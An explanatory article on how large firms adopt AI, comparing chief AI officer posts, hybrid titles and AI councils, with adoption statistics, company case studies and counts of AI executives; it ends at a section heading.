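# Chief AI officers, company AI policy and workforce-wide AI training in large firms

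## What a large company takes on when it adopts AI

When a large company adopts artificial intelligence (AI), it gives its staff new tools, sets rules for using them and makes somebody answerable for the results. Banks and retailers had already used machine learning, software that finds patterns in data, for many years. Specialist teams built models to score loans or forecast demand, and most employees never touched them. Generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request, spread use beyond those teams. Business adoption jumped after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They take instructions in ordinary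 language, so lawyers, recruiters and salespeople could start using them as early as engineers did.

In official statistics from the United States, Britain and the European Union, "large" firms are the top size class, those with 250 or more employees.

### The executives who already held a piece of it

A company's board of directors represents its shareholders. It appoints the chief executive officer (CEO), approves strategy and oversees risk, but leaves daily management to the CEO, who divides authority among the other executives. Before generative AI arrived, the chief information officer (CIO) ran internal systems such as email and accounting software, and managed the contracts behind them. The chief technology officer (CTO) usually managed the engineers and the technology in the company's products, though in some companies one person was both CIO and CTO. The chief data officer, a newer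 post, set standards for how the company collects, stores and shares data. The chief risk officer, most common in banks and insurers, worked out what could go wrong and set limits. The head of human resources controlled hiring, job descriptions, training and discipline.

Suppose an insurer wants software that reads claims letters and drafts the replies. No single executive can approve the whole project. The CIO signs the contract, and the CTO's engineers may have to connect the product to the claims system. The letters contain medical details, so the chief data officer has to decide whether they may go to an outside supplier. The chief risk officer wants to know how often the drafts are wrong. Human resources has to rewrite the job of the people who used to draft the replies, and the head of claims, who is paying, wants everything done by spring.

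Ordinary software raised some of these questions too, but a CIO could test it once and expect it to behave the same way afterwards. An LLM can answer the same question differently on different days, and its wrong answers can be fluently written. Approving the product therefore does not show that its output is good enough for a particular job. Some companies have responded by appointing a chief AI officer (CAIO), a senior executive responsible for the company's use of AI as a whole, and the title is becoming more common. Others leave these responsibilities with the departments that already had them and coordinate through a committee.

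### What employees actually receive

The simplest tool is a chat assistant, which responds to questions employees type or documents they upload. Companies buy business versions under contracts that normally limit what the supplier may do with the company's data. Researchers studied 973 organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for companies, and used an automated classifier to sort 8.7 million messages into 60 kinds of task, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. No single use dominated. Engineers leaned towards debugging, finance staff towards accounts and tax, and sales staff towards sales and marketing. The breakdown depends on the classifier's accuracy.

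A second form of assistant is built into office software, where it can summarise an email thread, draft a slide or write a spreadsheet formula. It can often search the employee's own files and messages too. This makes it more useful than a separate chat window, but it also means that the contents of a badly protected folder, which nobody used to find, can appear in an answer.

An AI assistant answers when asked, while an AI agent carries out a series of steps in other software. Coding tools began as assistants that completed a programmer's next line. Current ones can also work as agents, taking a written request, changing many files, running the tests and returning the result.

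An AI agent that handles supplier invoices starts work when an employee gives it a goal or at a scheduled time. The language model chooses a step, such as opening an invoice, and ordinary software performs that step in the company's accounting system and returns the result. The model then chooses the next step, and the process repeats until the model marks the job finished or reaches a point where the company requires a person's approval. The agent needs a login and permissions, as a new employee does, and somebody has to decide how wide those permissions are. An assistant's wrong answer does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent with payment rights can pay the wrong supplier by itself.

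Companies pay for AI tools mainly by the seat or by usage. A seat is one employee's paid licence, usually at a fixed monthly price. At an illustrative $30 a month, 20,000 seats cost $7.2 million a year whether or not anybody logs in. If only 6,000 people use theirs, the company is paying $100 a month for each user. Usage charges rise with consumption, which suppliers commonly measure in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

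Agents make usage-based bills hard to predict, because a model generally rereads the earlier steps of a job before choosing the next one. If each step adds *k* tokens, a job of *n* steps involves reading about *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. At 2,000 tokens a step, a ten-step job involves reading 110,000 tokens and a fifty-step job 2.55 million, about 23 times as many. Suppliers often discount text that the model has just read, so costs grow more slowly than token counts. But a few enthusiastic teams can still outspend a department of occasional users, and companies billed by usage tend to set spending limits.

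### How many firms use AI

The main American source on business use of AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks a panel of 1.2 million businesses, in rotating groups of 200,000, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8% of all firms and 37% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Both rates have since risen. The national rate reached 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that charts the Bureau's data. For the largest firms, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated an average of 40.7% over the six surveys to 4 October.

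The Office for National Statistics reports that 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. A separate government survey found that adoption rose from 16% to 32% in a year (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses for that survey between January and April 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026).

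The share of EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a digest of a report by Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. National rates in 2025 ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. In 2024, large firms were about three times as likely as the average firm to use AI, according to the Eurostat figures in Inzonex's *EU AI adoption by enterprise size*.

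| Place and date | Firms in the overall rate | Overall rate | Firms with 250+ staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to 4 October 2026 | All employers | 24.6% | 40.7% (six-survey average) | Kent Applied; Willison |
| United Kingdom, June 2026 | 10 or more staff | 35% | 49% | ONS |
| European Union, 2024 | 10 or more staff | 13.5% | 41.2% | Inzonex |

Large firms lead in AI adoption everywhere, but adoption rates are hard to compare across countries because statistical agencies count different firms, ask different questions and publish at different times.

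Even within one country, a change in a survey's wording can shift the figures more than the underlying trend does. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about using AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest American firms said yes that September. It then asked about AI in any business function, and by February 2026 about 30% said yes. A chart that joined the two series would show a sharp rise that came largely from the new wording. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The figures in the table predate that change.

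### Why adoption and regular use are different measures

A firm counts as an adopter if one team uses AI for one purpose. Imagine ten companies, nine with 10 employees each and one with 910. Only the largest has adopted AI, and a fifth of its employees (182 people) use it. The adoption rate among firms is 10%. The employment-weighted rate, which is the share of workers whose employer has adopted AI, is 91%. The share of workers who use AI is about 18%.

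Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms and employ 56% of workers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). Allen compared three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms whose executives reported using AI. Allen thinks these figures differ probably mostly because the surveys sampled different groups and counted different things.

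Firm size cannot fully explain the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey by employment for almost the same months, which raises the rate only from 18% to 32%. That is still 46 percentage points below the executives' figure. Question wording and the choice of respondent may account for some of the remaining difference. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

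By another count, 55.9% of businesses in a sample from Ramp, a spending-management company, paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026*, a comparison by the AI investor Benaich (2026). The FRED Blog presents this as more than half of all businesses, but the sample consists of Ramp's customers. Benaich also notes that companies may pay for subscriptions their staff rarely use, and that free tools don't appear in payment data.

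Regular use is much lower than the adoption figures suggest. In Allen's data, 12% of American workers used generative AI daily in November 2025. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that 45.2% of workers used it for work at all by May 2026, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of working hours. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it.

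The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, the 2025 wave of its telephone survey, found that an average of 30% of staff used AI in firms that had adopted it. The ONS found in June 2026 that only 9% of adopting businesses with 250 or more employees described their use as extensive. Large businesses were also much more likely than small ones to be unsure how many of their staff used AI.

Employees can also use AI in their work before the company has formally adopted it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* documents firms where this happens, as well as firms that have adopted AI but whose workers do not use it in their tasks. Employees' use of tools that the company has not approved is usually called shadow AI. An executive who knows only that the company has adopted AI does not know whether most staff use it or which tools they use.

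### Responsibility, rules and access

Every company that gives AI to its staff has to decide who is responsible by assigning decision rights, the formal authority to approve, fund, change or stop a project. Somebody must be able to switch off the invoice agent, for example, at any time without calling a meeting. The company also has to set rules, normally in an AI use policy, on which tools staff may use, with what data and with what checks. The policy would specify whether the agent may pay an invoice or only prepare the payment, and the sum above which a person must review it.

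The company still has to decide who gets access and training. Seats cost money, and a company may give them to everybody, to some departments or to those who ask. Employees also need to learn what the tools get wrong. The ONS reports that about 18% of businesses with 100 to 249 employees say a lack of expertise has delayed adoption. Among businesses with ten or more staff that report this barrier, around 62% train or retrain existing employees.

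A company's decisions about AI policy, tools, training and leadership constrain one another. If it sets a strict policy but approves no tool, staff must either go without AI or use a personal account. If it buys licenses but sets no rules, each employee has to guess whether a client's contract may go into the chat window. A chief AI officer who can write the policy but does not control the license budget or the training calendar has to persuade the people who do.

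### What a survey, a before-and-after comparison and a trial can show

Much of the published evidence cannot show whether any of this makes people more productive. A survey with a good sample is the right way to learn how many employees use AI or what they think of it. It is weak evidence of AI's effects, because it records only what people report at one moment, people judge their own speed poorly, and users differ from non-users to begin with. Jones's (2026) study for the polling company Gallup, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that American employees who use AI at work report gains in speed and creativity, but are also more likely to hold good jobs already.

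If employees who use AI produce more than those who don't, AI may not be the reason. More productive employees may be more likely to use it, or something else may explain both. Suppose AI users in a company finish 12 reports a week and non-users finish 9. If the users were already finishing 11 before they had the tool, AI accounts for at most one of the three extra reports. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* shows that firms with broader AI use tend to perform better commercially. AI may be the reason, but the ONS has found that better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI, so good management could explain both the AI use and the performance.

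A before-and-after comparison follows the same people over time, which removes fixed differences between them. It cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes during those months, such as a busy season or a new manager. The weakest version relies on memory. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI, but no one had timed them beforehand. Records are more reliable than memory, and adding a comparison group is better still. If output rises from 9 reports to 11 among staff with the tool, and from 9 to 10.5 among similar staff without it, the tool's likely contribution is half a report rather than two.

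In a randomised trial, the company assigns access or training by lottery. With enough people in each group, talent, motivation and workload are spread about evenly, so a later difference in results larger than chance would produce is due to the tool or training. If a company assigns licences this way, only 40% of recipients use them, and average output among all recipients rises by 4%, the gain among actual users is about 10%, provided that an unused licence has no effect. The 4% figure measures the effect of buying licences, and the 10% figure measures the effect of using them. People in the other group may also receive AI-written drafts from colleagues or borrow a login, which makes the comparison less reliable. A trial of one task over a few weeks is also weak evidence of how the tool will affect the whole company's output a year later.

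Researchers can measure the effects of AI licences and training by assigning them to employees at random, because a large company has thousands to hand out. They can't do the same within one company for a chief AI officer or an AI policy, because a company has one officer and usually one policy at a time. The evidence on those consists mostly of surveys and comparisons between companies, many of them published by firms that sell AI or advice about it.

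## How companies assign responsibility for AI

Most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use if costs went over the approved limit, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey*. An AI agent billed by usage can run up a large bill in that time.

Large companies assign authority over AI decisions in three main ways. Some create a dedicated chief AI officer role. Some add AI to an existing executive's job and give that person a hybrid title, such as chief data and AI officer. Others share the responsibility among several executives, who coordinate through an AI council with members from technology, legal, risk, human resources and the business units.

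### The dedicated role

A chief AI officer with full powers decides which projects go ahead, which suppliers the company uses and when to retire a system. At an insurer that wants software to draft replies to claims letters, the officer would rank the project against requests from other departments, agree with the chief data officer on which letters the supplier may see, and set the error rate at which the company must stop using the software, while the head of claims would still run the claims department.

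Money for AI tools can come from a central budget that the chief AI officer spends, or from the departments that want the tools. A central budget lets the officer buy shared systems that no single department would pay for, but departments may ask for tools they barely use, because the tools cost them nothing. Departments that pay for their own tools ask for less, but they can also ignore the officer. Only 18% of chief AI officers fully control AI investment decisions, according to IBM (2026), which sells AI software and consulting.

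When something goes wrong with an AI system, the chief AI officer answers for the company's general arrangements, such as testing, monitoring and keeping a list of the systems in use. The head of the department using the system answers for its work, so at an insurer the head of claims is responsible for the letters sent to customers. If the software drafts a refusal of a valid claim and a clerk sends it, the head of claims can blame the tool and the chief AI officer can blame the clerk, unless the company wrote down beforehand who had to check what. Creating the post does not always change who answers to the board for AI. According to Digital Journal's *The Chief AI Officer rush is an ownership question* (2026), the CIO still does.

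The role of chief AI officer fails when a company gives someone the title without the authority, because everyone else then assumes the officer is handling AI.

In March 2024 the Biden administration ordered all federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers to oversee their AI and reduce its risks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do You Really Need a Chief AI Officer?* The order did not apply to companies.

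### The hybrid title

Honeywell Aerospace, Boeing, GE Healthcare, HCA Healthcare and the Japanese bank MUFG have all created posts that combine AI and data, according to Business Standard's *Indian-origin executives in demand to helm C-suite AI strategy globally* (2026). Mastercard also has a chief AI and data officer, Greg Ulrich, who spent much of 2024 helping the business work out where it could responsibly experiment and by 2025 was mostly expanding the tools that had worked, according to Lazzaro's *Maturing AI, business impact, and agents galore* (2025).

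A chief data officer who takes on AI already has a staff, a budget and a place in the meetings where executives debate priorities. The board also knows whom to call after a failure, because one person is responsible for both the data and the AI system that used it.

Schmitt (2024, revised 2026), of the University of Oxford, explains in *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* why companies have usually handled new technology through hybrid titles. A hybrid title adds no post to the C-suite (a company's group of "chief" officers), so it avoids the disputes over responsibilities that a new senior post causes. The executive can also act sooner, because colleagues already accept their authority.

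The weakness of having a chief data and AI officer is that one person has two jobs. Schmitt expects a slower response to AI risks, because the executive must still spend time on the old job. An officer in the middle of a difficult database move may not notice for weeks that the claims software has begun to make new kinds of mistakes. Schmitt also expects a shortage of skills for one of the two jobs. Running a company's databases well is poor preparation for judging when staff should overrule a model, and a team that hires for one skill will tend to neglect the other.

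### Shared responsibility

Under a council, the CIO decides on systems, the chief risk officer on acceptable error, and the legal chief on exposure to lawsuits, while the council takes cases that span these domains. The business unit that wants the tool usually pays, because a council seldom has its own budget. Even a central budget may not settle who decides. According to Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth*, which draws on a 2026 survey, AI funding is concentrating in central technology departments faster than decision-making authority is.

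Accountability is hardest to trace when a council oversees AI. A wrongly refused claim may involve a weak model, badly chosen data, a hurried review and a misread rule, each the responsibility of a different member. People inside and outside the company then can't tell which executive answers for the decision. Schmitt also sees this problem with hybrid titles, but a council has more people who could be responsible.

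Councils are also slow, and a department that expects to wait months for an answer may not ask. Council members have different incentives and time horizons, and a council that needs everyone's consent will reject many proposals. If five members can each block a proposal, and each independently approves nine out of ten, only 59% get through (0.9^5). Real members tend to object to the same proposals, so the true figure would be higher, but each additional member with a veto still lowers it.

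A council suits a company with few AI projects or with executives who already work well together. Councils do not appear in job titles, so researchers who count chief AI officers cannot tell a company with an active council from one where nobody is in charge of AI.

### Why cloud computing needed no new executive

Earlier technologies also affected every department. Enterprise resource planning software linked accounts, stock and orders, and cloud computing moved companies' programs and data onto rented machines. Both were important, but neither created a lasting new top executive role, because the CIO and CTO took responsibility for them. Importance therefore can't explain why AI has created one, and Schmitt looks for the reason in how the technology works.

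Earlier systems followed instructions that people had written. If accounting software pays an invoice twice, somebody can find the faulty rule and correct it. Executives had to make these systems work together, which CIOs were good at. An AI system's output comes from patterns it learned, and nobody specified its content. When a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, software is doing part of the assessment that a loan officer used to do.

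Schmitt argues that three properties follow from this. The first is that accountability for judgments spreads out. The people who built the model, chose its training data, connected it to the bank's systems and accepted its recommendation all contributed to the refusal, so identifying who operated the system does not settle who is accountable. The loan officer, who is supposed to check the model's recommendations, may also come to trust them too much when they sound confident.

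AI governance also covers how a model is trained. Rules for cloud computing dealt with access, data movement and reliability, but someone also has to ask what data trained an AI model, what goal its makers set, and under which conditions it performs worse. A company that buys its language model cannot choose the training data, but it can question the supplier, test the model on its own cases and write its instructions. Schmitt argues that executives cannot leave such choices to technicians, because these choices determine what the company will later have to answer for.

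Finally, systems change after deployment, so somebody has to keep checking them. A model's accuracy can fall because customers change, the mix of cases shifts, or staff learn to phrase requests to get the answer they want.

The distinctive claim is that the work goes beyond any existing job only when all three properties occur together. If accountability is spread out but the rest is simple, the legal or risk department can treat it as a compliance matter. If the only difficulty is how a model was trained, the CIO can settle it once. If a system drifts but makes no judgments that matter, engineers can monitor it. The claim can be tested in a statistical model of which firms appoint a chief AI officer, where the product of the three properties should help predict appointments even after controlling for each property separately.

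Nobody has run that test, and Schmitt's data cannot measure the three properties because they record job titles. Banks are a partial counterexample. Their credit-scoring models had all three properties for decades, and risk departments managed them without a new executive. Schmitt responds that the theory does not cover such cases, because the problem never reaches the top executives when AI stays inside one function. On that reading, the main change after 2022 was that AI spread further inside companies, which would also fit a simpler explanation, that firms with more AI appoint more AI leaders.

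### The problems a new executive is supposed to solve

Schmitt predicts three problems for companies whose AI has these properties. First, several executives share authority over each decision, and none has full authority over it. Second, companies could divide responsibility for earlier technology by system or process, but no single department owns a judgment that a model makes. Third, decisions stall, or the executive who moves first makes them.

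The costs of failure also fall on the whole firm, while the benefits stay with one unit. Suppose the drafting software saves the claims department $2.5 million a year but has a 5% chance each year of a failure that costs the insurer $60 million in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The insurer's expected loss is $3 million a year, which is more than the software saves. But if the claims department would bear only $5 million of that $60 million, its expected loss is just $250,000 a year, so it goes ahead.

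Now suppose $500,000 of extra checking would halve the risk. It would cut the insurer's expected loss by $1.5 million and turn the project into a gain of $500,000 a year. But it would save the claims department only $125,000, so the department has no reason to pay for it. Someone responsible for the full $60 million, with the authority to require the checks, would have a reason to do so.

The remaining problem is executives' limited time. Models need monitoring and replacing, departments compete for the same specialists, and suppliers keep changing their products. Dealing with all this takes time from the jobs those executives already hold.

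From these problems Schmitt derives five functions that somebody must perform:

- **Integration** coordinates AI across departments, systems and suppliers.
- **Governance and risk** makes the company as a whole face the costs that a single unit would ignore.
- **Strategy and vision** sets the direction.
- **Value creation** picks the projects worth paying for and expands them.
- **Change leadership** prepares staff to work with systems whose advice they have to weigh.

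All three designs have to cover the same five functions. A dedicated officer handles them as a single job, a hybrid officer handles them alongside another job, and a council divides them among several people. Companies mention governance and risk least when they announce appointments, although that function is the strongest reason for a separate post.

Schmitt expects a company's choice of design to depend mostly on the executives it already has. A hybrid title is likely where one executive's responsibilities are growing and AI runs on systems that this person controls. A council is likely where several strong executives each control part of the systems, and a new post is likely where no executive has a natural claim to AI. Two companies with the same AI problem could therefore reasonably choose different designs. Schmitt's data give this explanation little support so far, since firms that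 already had a chief data or chief digital officer were no more likely than others to choose a hybrid title.

Schmitt predicts that a dedicated AI officer will make a company's handling of AI more coherent only if the officer has a seat in the top team, control of a budget and formal decision rights. Without these, Schmitt expects the appointment to do little, and possibly to do harm by adding another person with a partial claim to responsibilities that executives already contest. Some companies may appoint an officer to copy rivals or look modern, and Schmitt expects this to muddle authority.

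### Hub and spoke at Schneider Electric

Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical and automation equipment, had AI research teams from the 1980s. In mid-2021 its board decided to expand AI beyond research. That November the company named Philippe Rambach its first chief AI officer and opened a global AI Hub (Schneider Electric, 2021). Rambach had joined in 2010 and had most recently run the commercial side of industrial automation.

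In a hub-and-spoke model, a central AI team sets standards and tools, while teams inside the business units build and run the applications. At Schneider Electric, the hub's specialists also join the teams that build. Rambach explained in CDO Magazine's *Schneider Electric CAIO* (2026) that a few members of the hub each look after one business line or internal function, such as supply chain or human resources. They learn its leaders' goals and manage an 18-month plan of AI projects. Projects start from a need, such as an overloaded service department.

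A squad then takes on each project and stays with it from first idea to daily use. It includes people who know the work, a product owner, IT staff, AI specialists and people responsible for training users, plus sales staff if the product is for customers. Rambach's reason for keeping one squad throughout is that AI demonstrations are extremely easy to make and the difficulty comes afterwards. A squad that will have to run the finished system asks early on whether the data exists and whether staff will use the tool.

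The squads work on a shared platform, which fetches data from wherever the company keeps it, runs the model and returns the result to the product that needs it. If 20 squads each built their own connections to ten systems, the company would have 200 connections to maintain. With a platform it needs 30, ten to the systems and 20 to the squads. Squads also reuse the core of one another's work. The software that shifts energy use to suit a house is largely the same as the software for an office block, and finance, customer care and supply chain can search different documents with the same technology. But squads have less freedom, since Rambach wants "one decision for Schneider" on technology and does not let every team try every tool.

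Published accounts disagree on some details. Rogerson (2022), in *Schneider Electric accelerates AI strategy*, reported that Schneider had put more than 200 people into AI roles by November 2022. RBC, a Canadian bank, puts the hub at about 350 people within 12 months, including the hub's own compliance squad. RBC also says Rambach reports to the executive committee, but according to Schneider's announcement and Rambach's interview, he reports to the chief digital officer, Peter Weckesser.

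That reporting line places Rambach one level below the position that Schmitt's theory calls for. Rambach has had other sources of authority: a mandate from the board, control of the platform, and a superior who also runs the digital systems that AI depends on. Schneider presents the model as a success after five years, but nearly all the evidence comes from Schneider, and nobody has compared the company with similar firms organised differently. A weakness of a hub is that business units must wait or bypass it when they want more squads than it can staff.

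### SAP, Heineken, IBM and Target

The German software company SAP appointed Philipp Herzig chief AI officer in 2024 and made him chief technology officer as well in early 2025, according to TechTarget's *Changes to SAP leadership reflect AI, cloud shifts*. SAP now lists him only as chief technology officer, on an Extended Board that prepares decisions for the Executive Board to make. In March 2026 the chief executive, Christian Klein, handed oversight of sales to a colleague in a reorganisation meant to focus the Executive Board on AI, according to Bloomberg's *SAP CEO Klein Reorganizes Board to Focus on Developing AI* (2026). Combining the two posts makes sense for SAP because most of its AI goes into the software it sells, so separate AI and technology chiefs would be directing the same engineers.

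Heineken hired Surajeet Ghosh, who had applied AI in several industries, from outside the company because it wanted to build its AI abilities almost from scratch, according to IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer*. Ghosh says an early analysis of Instagram advertising for two of the company's beers helped raise sales by 30%. The article does not specify which sales rose or what they would have been otherwise, so the figure is weak evidence of the post's value.

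IBM has no chief AI officer, although it has published much of the survey research on the role. Its staff name Joanne Wright, senior vice president for transformation and operations, as the nearest equivalent. Wright is accountable for how AI changes the way IBM works, but says, "I don't 'own' AI." Each leader is responsible for adoption in their own teams, while Wright removes obstacles and keeps separate projects compatible. Wright has a great deal of authority without an AI title because IBM's operations already run through Wright's office.

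Target, the American retailer, appointed Chandhu Nair as its first chief AI officer in August 2026. Nair came from a rival chain, Lowe's, where he ran stores, data, AI and innovation, and he promised a "more coordinated approach" (Constantin, 2026, *Target appoints its first chief AI officer*). Target expects him to work with its technology and leadership teams (Bancod, 2026, *Target Taps Chandhu Nair as Chief AI Officer*). He is a senior vice president. The published descriptions of his job mention coordination and partnership but not a budget or the power to stop projects, so Target may have given him less than Schmitt thinks the post needs.

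### Reporting lines, insiders and outsiders

Chief AI officers report to almost every kind of senior executive, and they disagree about which is best. Andrew Chin of the asset manager AllianceBernstein reports to the chief operating officer and insisted that he not report to a technology executive (Kell, 2025, *You just hired your first CAIO. Now what?*). He argues that AI should focus on "the outcomes, not on the tools". Ashok Srivastava of Intuit, which makes accounting software, reports to the chief technology officer, and the two plan together which AI products to build.

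AI officers tend to take on their superiors' targets, so an officer under a technology chief will think about products and one under an operations chief will think about how staff work. Intuit focuses on using AI in its product, while Chin at AllianceBernstein talks about redesigning the firm's workflows.

At Principal Financial Group, an insurance and investment company, the chief data and analytics officer, Rajesh Arora, reports to the CIO, Kathy Kay, and some of their work overlaps. They share talks with established software suppliers, while Arora leads talks with start-ups and large AI companies such as OpenAI. Dividing the work by type of supplier is a simple way to keep two executives from negotiating against each other, but it depends on the two getting along.

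Schmitt wants the officer close to the chief executive, because one person can settle a conflict between two business units only at that level. According to IBM, a significant number of officers report to the chief executive or the board. Tim Crawford, who founded the research firm AVOA and advises CIOs, thinks many do better as senior vice presidents or heads of a company-wide function, where they coordinate other executives without competing with them.

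Companies also differ on whether to promote an insider or recruit from outside. Chin was promoted after nearly three decades at AllianceBernstein, including a period as chief risk officer, and Srivastava after nearly eight years as Intuit's chief data officer. Promotion suits a company that thinks the hard part is fitting AI into existing work, because an insider knows where the work gets stuck and whom to ask. Advocates of recruiting expect an outsider to question old habits and be stricter about returns, but to need more time to adjust to the company's culture.

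Whether a company picks an insider or an outsider depends partly on how much AI it has already built. Schneider had scattered projects to bring together and chose an insider, while Heineken had built little and looked outside the company. These are two cases that companies and journalists chose to describe, and they do not show that either kind of officer gets better results.

### Arguments against a separate post

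Crawford compares the chief AI officer with the chief digital officer, which many companies hurriedly appointed about a decade ago. Outside hires sometimes struggled because they "weren't as in tune with the business", and digital transformation often fell back on the CIO. Chief digital officers lasted 31 months on average, according to Implement Consulting Group's *The Chief AI Officer Paradox*, which cites research from the business school IMD. By its account, they typically arrived with momentum, ran into the core business's existing budgets and incentives, and gradually lost the ability to change anything.

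Jacob Dencik, who directs research at IBM's Institute for Business Value, replies that cloud computing and business software largely stayed inside the IT department, whereas every executive and potentially every employee has expectations of AI. That explains why a company needs coordination. Crawford agrees that it does, but says the CIO or the chief executive can provide it if accountability is clear. His objection applies most to outside hires, so a company can avoid much of the problem by promoting someone from within. Schmitt estimates a median tenure of 37 months for dedicated officers, which suggests that they are not leaving unusually fast, though this estimate comes from a different method than the 31-month average.

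Michael Wade of IMD and his co-authors, four of whom had been chief digital officers, accept that a chief AI officer can be useful for a while. The post can set priorities for the whole company and put one person in charge of its AI risks. It can also cause friction with the CIO, the CTO and the chief data officer, cost more than it brings in, and tempt its holder to pursue AI for its own sake. Estrada (2024) reports in *Is it time to appoint a Chief AI Officer?* that they recommend a fixed-term appointment, in which the officer builds up the company's abilities and then hands them to the business or technology departments. Wade sees the strongest case for appointing one where AI can greatly affect competitiveness, as in technology and finance.

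*When You Should (and Shouldn’t) Have an AI Leader in the C-suite* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) takes a similar view, treating the role as change management. It argues that nobody will need an executive to help them with AI once everyone uses it as easily as the internet.

Schmitt replies that a company should keep a dedicated AI officer while accountability stays spread out, training choices still matter and systems keep changing. In Schmitt's view, other executives should take over the work once rules and habits have made those problems routine. The disagreement is therefore partly about how soon that will happen. A company that expects its claims software to become as predictable as its accounting system within three years should give the officer a three-year contract. Agents that act by themselves and change with each new model make such predictability less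 likely. A fixed term also has a drawback, because department heads who dislike the officer's decisions can wait for the officer to leave.

Schmitt predicts that hybrid titles will turn into dedicated posts as AI becomes more central, while Wade and his co-authors expect companies to fold dedicated posts into other jobs, as SAP did. In Schmitt's data, three companies moved from hybrid to dedicated and four moved the other way, which is too few to show who is right.

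Others would give the job to the chief executive. *A Plea To Rethink The Chief AI Officer*, published in Chief Executive, describes companies that hire a chief AI officer and then return to business as usual as "all hat, no cattle". It compares the role to that of chief customer officers, many of whom became figureheads and gave other leaders a reason to think less about customers. It argues that the chief executive should set the AI agenda and make it part of every leader's job, with experts advising teams drawn from the people who control how fast a project moves. Birju Shah, a Northwestern University professor who used to run AI at Uber, reaches a related conclusion in Kellogg Insight (2025): most businesses, up to the size of the Fortune 500, need to train or change their existing executives, which doesn't have to mean creating a new post.

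Nearly three-quarters of chief executives call themselves the main decision-maker on AI, according to BCG, a consultancy. A chief executive has the seat, the budget and the decision rights that Schmitt considers necessary, and can overrule a department that keeps the benefits of a risky project and leaves the downsides to everyone else. But chief executives lack the time to monitor AI tools themselves. At the insurer, somebody has to read the monthly error figures for the claims software, notice that refusals have risen, and take the tool out of service that afternoon. If the chief executive keeps responsibility for AI, another person needs written authority to do this work.

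## How many companies have a chief AI officer, what power they hold and whether it helps

In a survey of 2,000 chief executives early in 2026, 76% reported that their organisation had a chief AI officer (IBM Institute for Business Value, *Rewiring the C-suite*, 2026). In August 2026 Schmitt searched a worldwide database of executives and found 258 organisations with a chief-level AI executive, including those with hybrid titles. The IBM figure implies 1,520 such organisations in its sample alone, about six times as many as Schmitt found worldwide.

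### Asking executives and counting names

IBM and the research company Oxford Economics ran the survey between February and April 2026. The organisations surveyed were large, with a median annual revenue or budget of $5.8 billion, and nearly four in five were public companies. Some coverage leaves out these details. Digital Journal, for example, reported that three in four organisations now have a chief AI officer.

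Schmitt instead counted people in BoardEx, a commercial database that records the titles and dates of board members and senior managers, mostly at listed companies and large private ones. A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in job titles returned 754 records. Schmitt removed 293 for vice presidents, directors and others below executive level, along with a few research posts and some records with missing or very early dates. That left 424 records at 374 organisations, some for people who had since moved on. In August 2026, 127 organisations had a dedicated chief AI officer and 134 had a hybrid title, with three in both groups. Adding organisations whose most senior AI executive is a "head of AI" brings the total to 310. Even the original 754 records, which include lower-ranking staff and former officers, are only about half of IBM's 1,520.

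Two other counts are closer to Schmitt's than to IBM's. *AI takes the lead*, by the organisation-chart publisher The Official Board, lists 286 chief AI officers in October 2025 among 45,000 companies with revenue above $100 million, or one company in 157. It covers only the top two levels below the chief executive. In September 2026 a census by ProfessionLens found a company-wide chief AI officer at 24 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and at 54 when it included titles such as chief data and AI officer.

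| Source | Date | Method | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Institute for Business Value | February to April 2026 | Survey of 2,000 chief executives | About 1,520 | 76% |
| ProfessionLens | September 2026 | Count in the Fortune 500, dedicated roles | 24 | 4.8% |
| ProfessionLens | September 2026 | The same, with hybrid titles | 54 | 10.8% |
| The Official Board | October 2025 | Organisation charts of 45,000 companies | 286 | 0.6% |
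| Schmitt | August 2026 | Worldwide executive database, with hybrid titles | 258 | No fixed total |

### Why the figures are so far apart

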